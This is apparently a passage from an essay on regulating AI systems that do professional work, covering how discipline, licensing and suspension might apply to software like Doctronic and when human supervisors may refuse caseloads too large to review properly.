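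Some forms of professional discipline have a close equivalent for software. Utah removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's drug list, much as a medical board might restrict what a doctor may prescribe. A regulator can also require a company to fix a fault and pass new tests, or it can suspend the system. Suspending one system could affect thousands of patients at once, so somebody must be ready to take over their care.

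Discipline is also supposed to deter, but the threat of losing a career can't deter software, so the penalty has to reach the company that sells it, through a fine or a ban on selling its products. Otherwise the company could withdraw a bad system and sell the same model under another name. A licence should therefore apply to a named company and a particular version of its software, and the disciplinary record should carry over to other products that use the same model.

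A full licence could make a dangerous system harder to remove. Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, whereas American states generally must offer professionals a hearing when they revoke a licence. England has so far avoided this problem by authorising firms such as Garfield.Law and holding a solicitor responsible for the software's work.

### When can a professional refuse a caseload?

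Blaming professionals for failing to supervise an impossible number of cases is hard to justify unless they can refuse cases. American public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, have faced this problem for decades. In 2006, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised them not to accept new cases if their workload prevented competent representation. In 2013, Florida's Supreme Court accepted that a public defender's office could use evidence about its overall caseload to decline new cases, without proving harm to individual clients.

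Such rules don't always protect the individual. In 2017, Missouri's Supreme Court put a public defender on probation for neglecting clients, despite arguments that he had been ill and had too many cases.

A professional who supervises machines should be able to refuse additional cases when there are too many to review properly in the time available. They should also be able to refuse if tests show that they catch too few errors at the required speed, if they can't see the original documents, or if they can't reject the machine's answer. A general dislike of AI isn't a good enough reason to refuse, because some people would use it to protect their jobs.

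The professional should give the employer the figures in writing and stop signing cases they cannot review. The employer would then have to reduce the load, hire more reviewers or show that sampling is safe, and should not be allowed to punish the person who objected. From that point, the firm should bear most of the responsibility for errors caused by the caseload. A professional who objects but keeps signing everything should still bear some, because clients will take the signature to mean that somebody checked the case.

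Refusing work can also hurt people. If the benefits office held back the 1,550 cases a day that its ten reviewers could not check properly, some claimants would run out of money. The office could instead pay the claims that the machine approved, subject to later checks, and have the reviewers check only proposed rejections. Professionals also need to refuse a case before they take responsibility for it. An anaesthesiologist, for example, cannot walk out halfway through an operation.

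A right to refuse cases does little when the supervisor owns the firm and earns more from every extra case. A regulator or an insurer would then have to limit the caseload.
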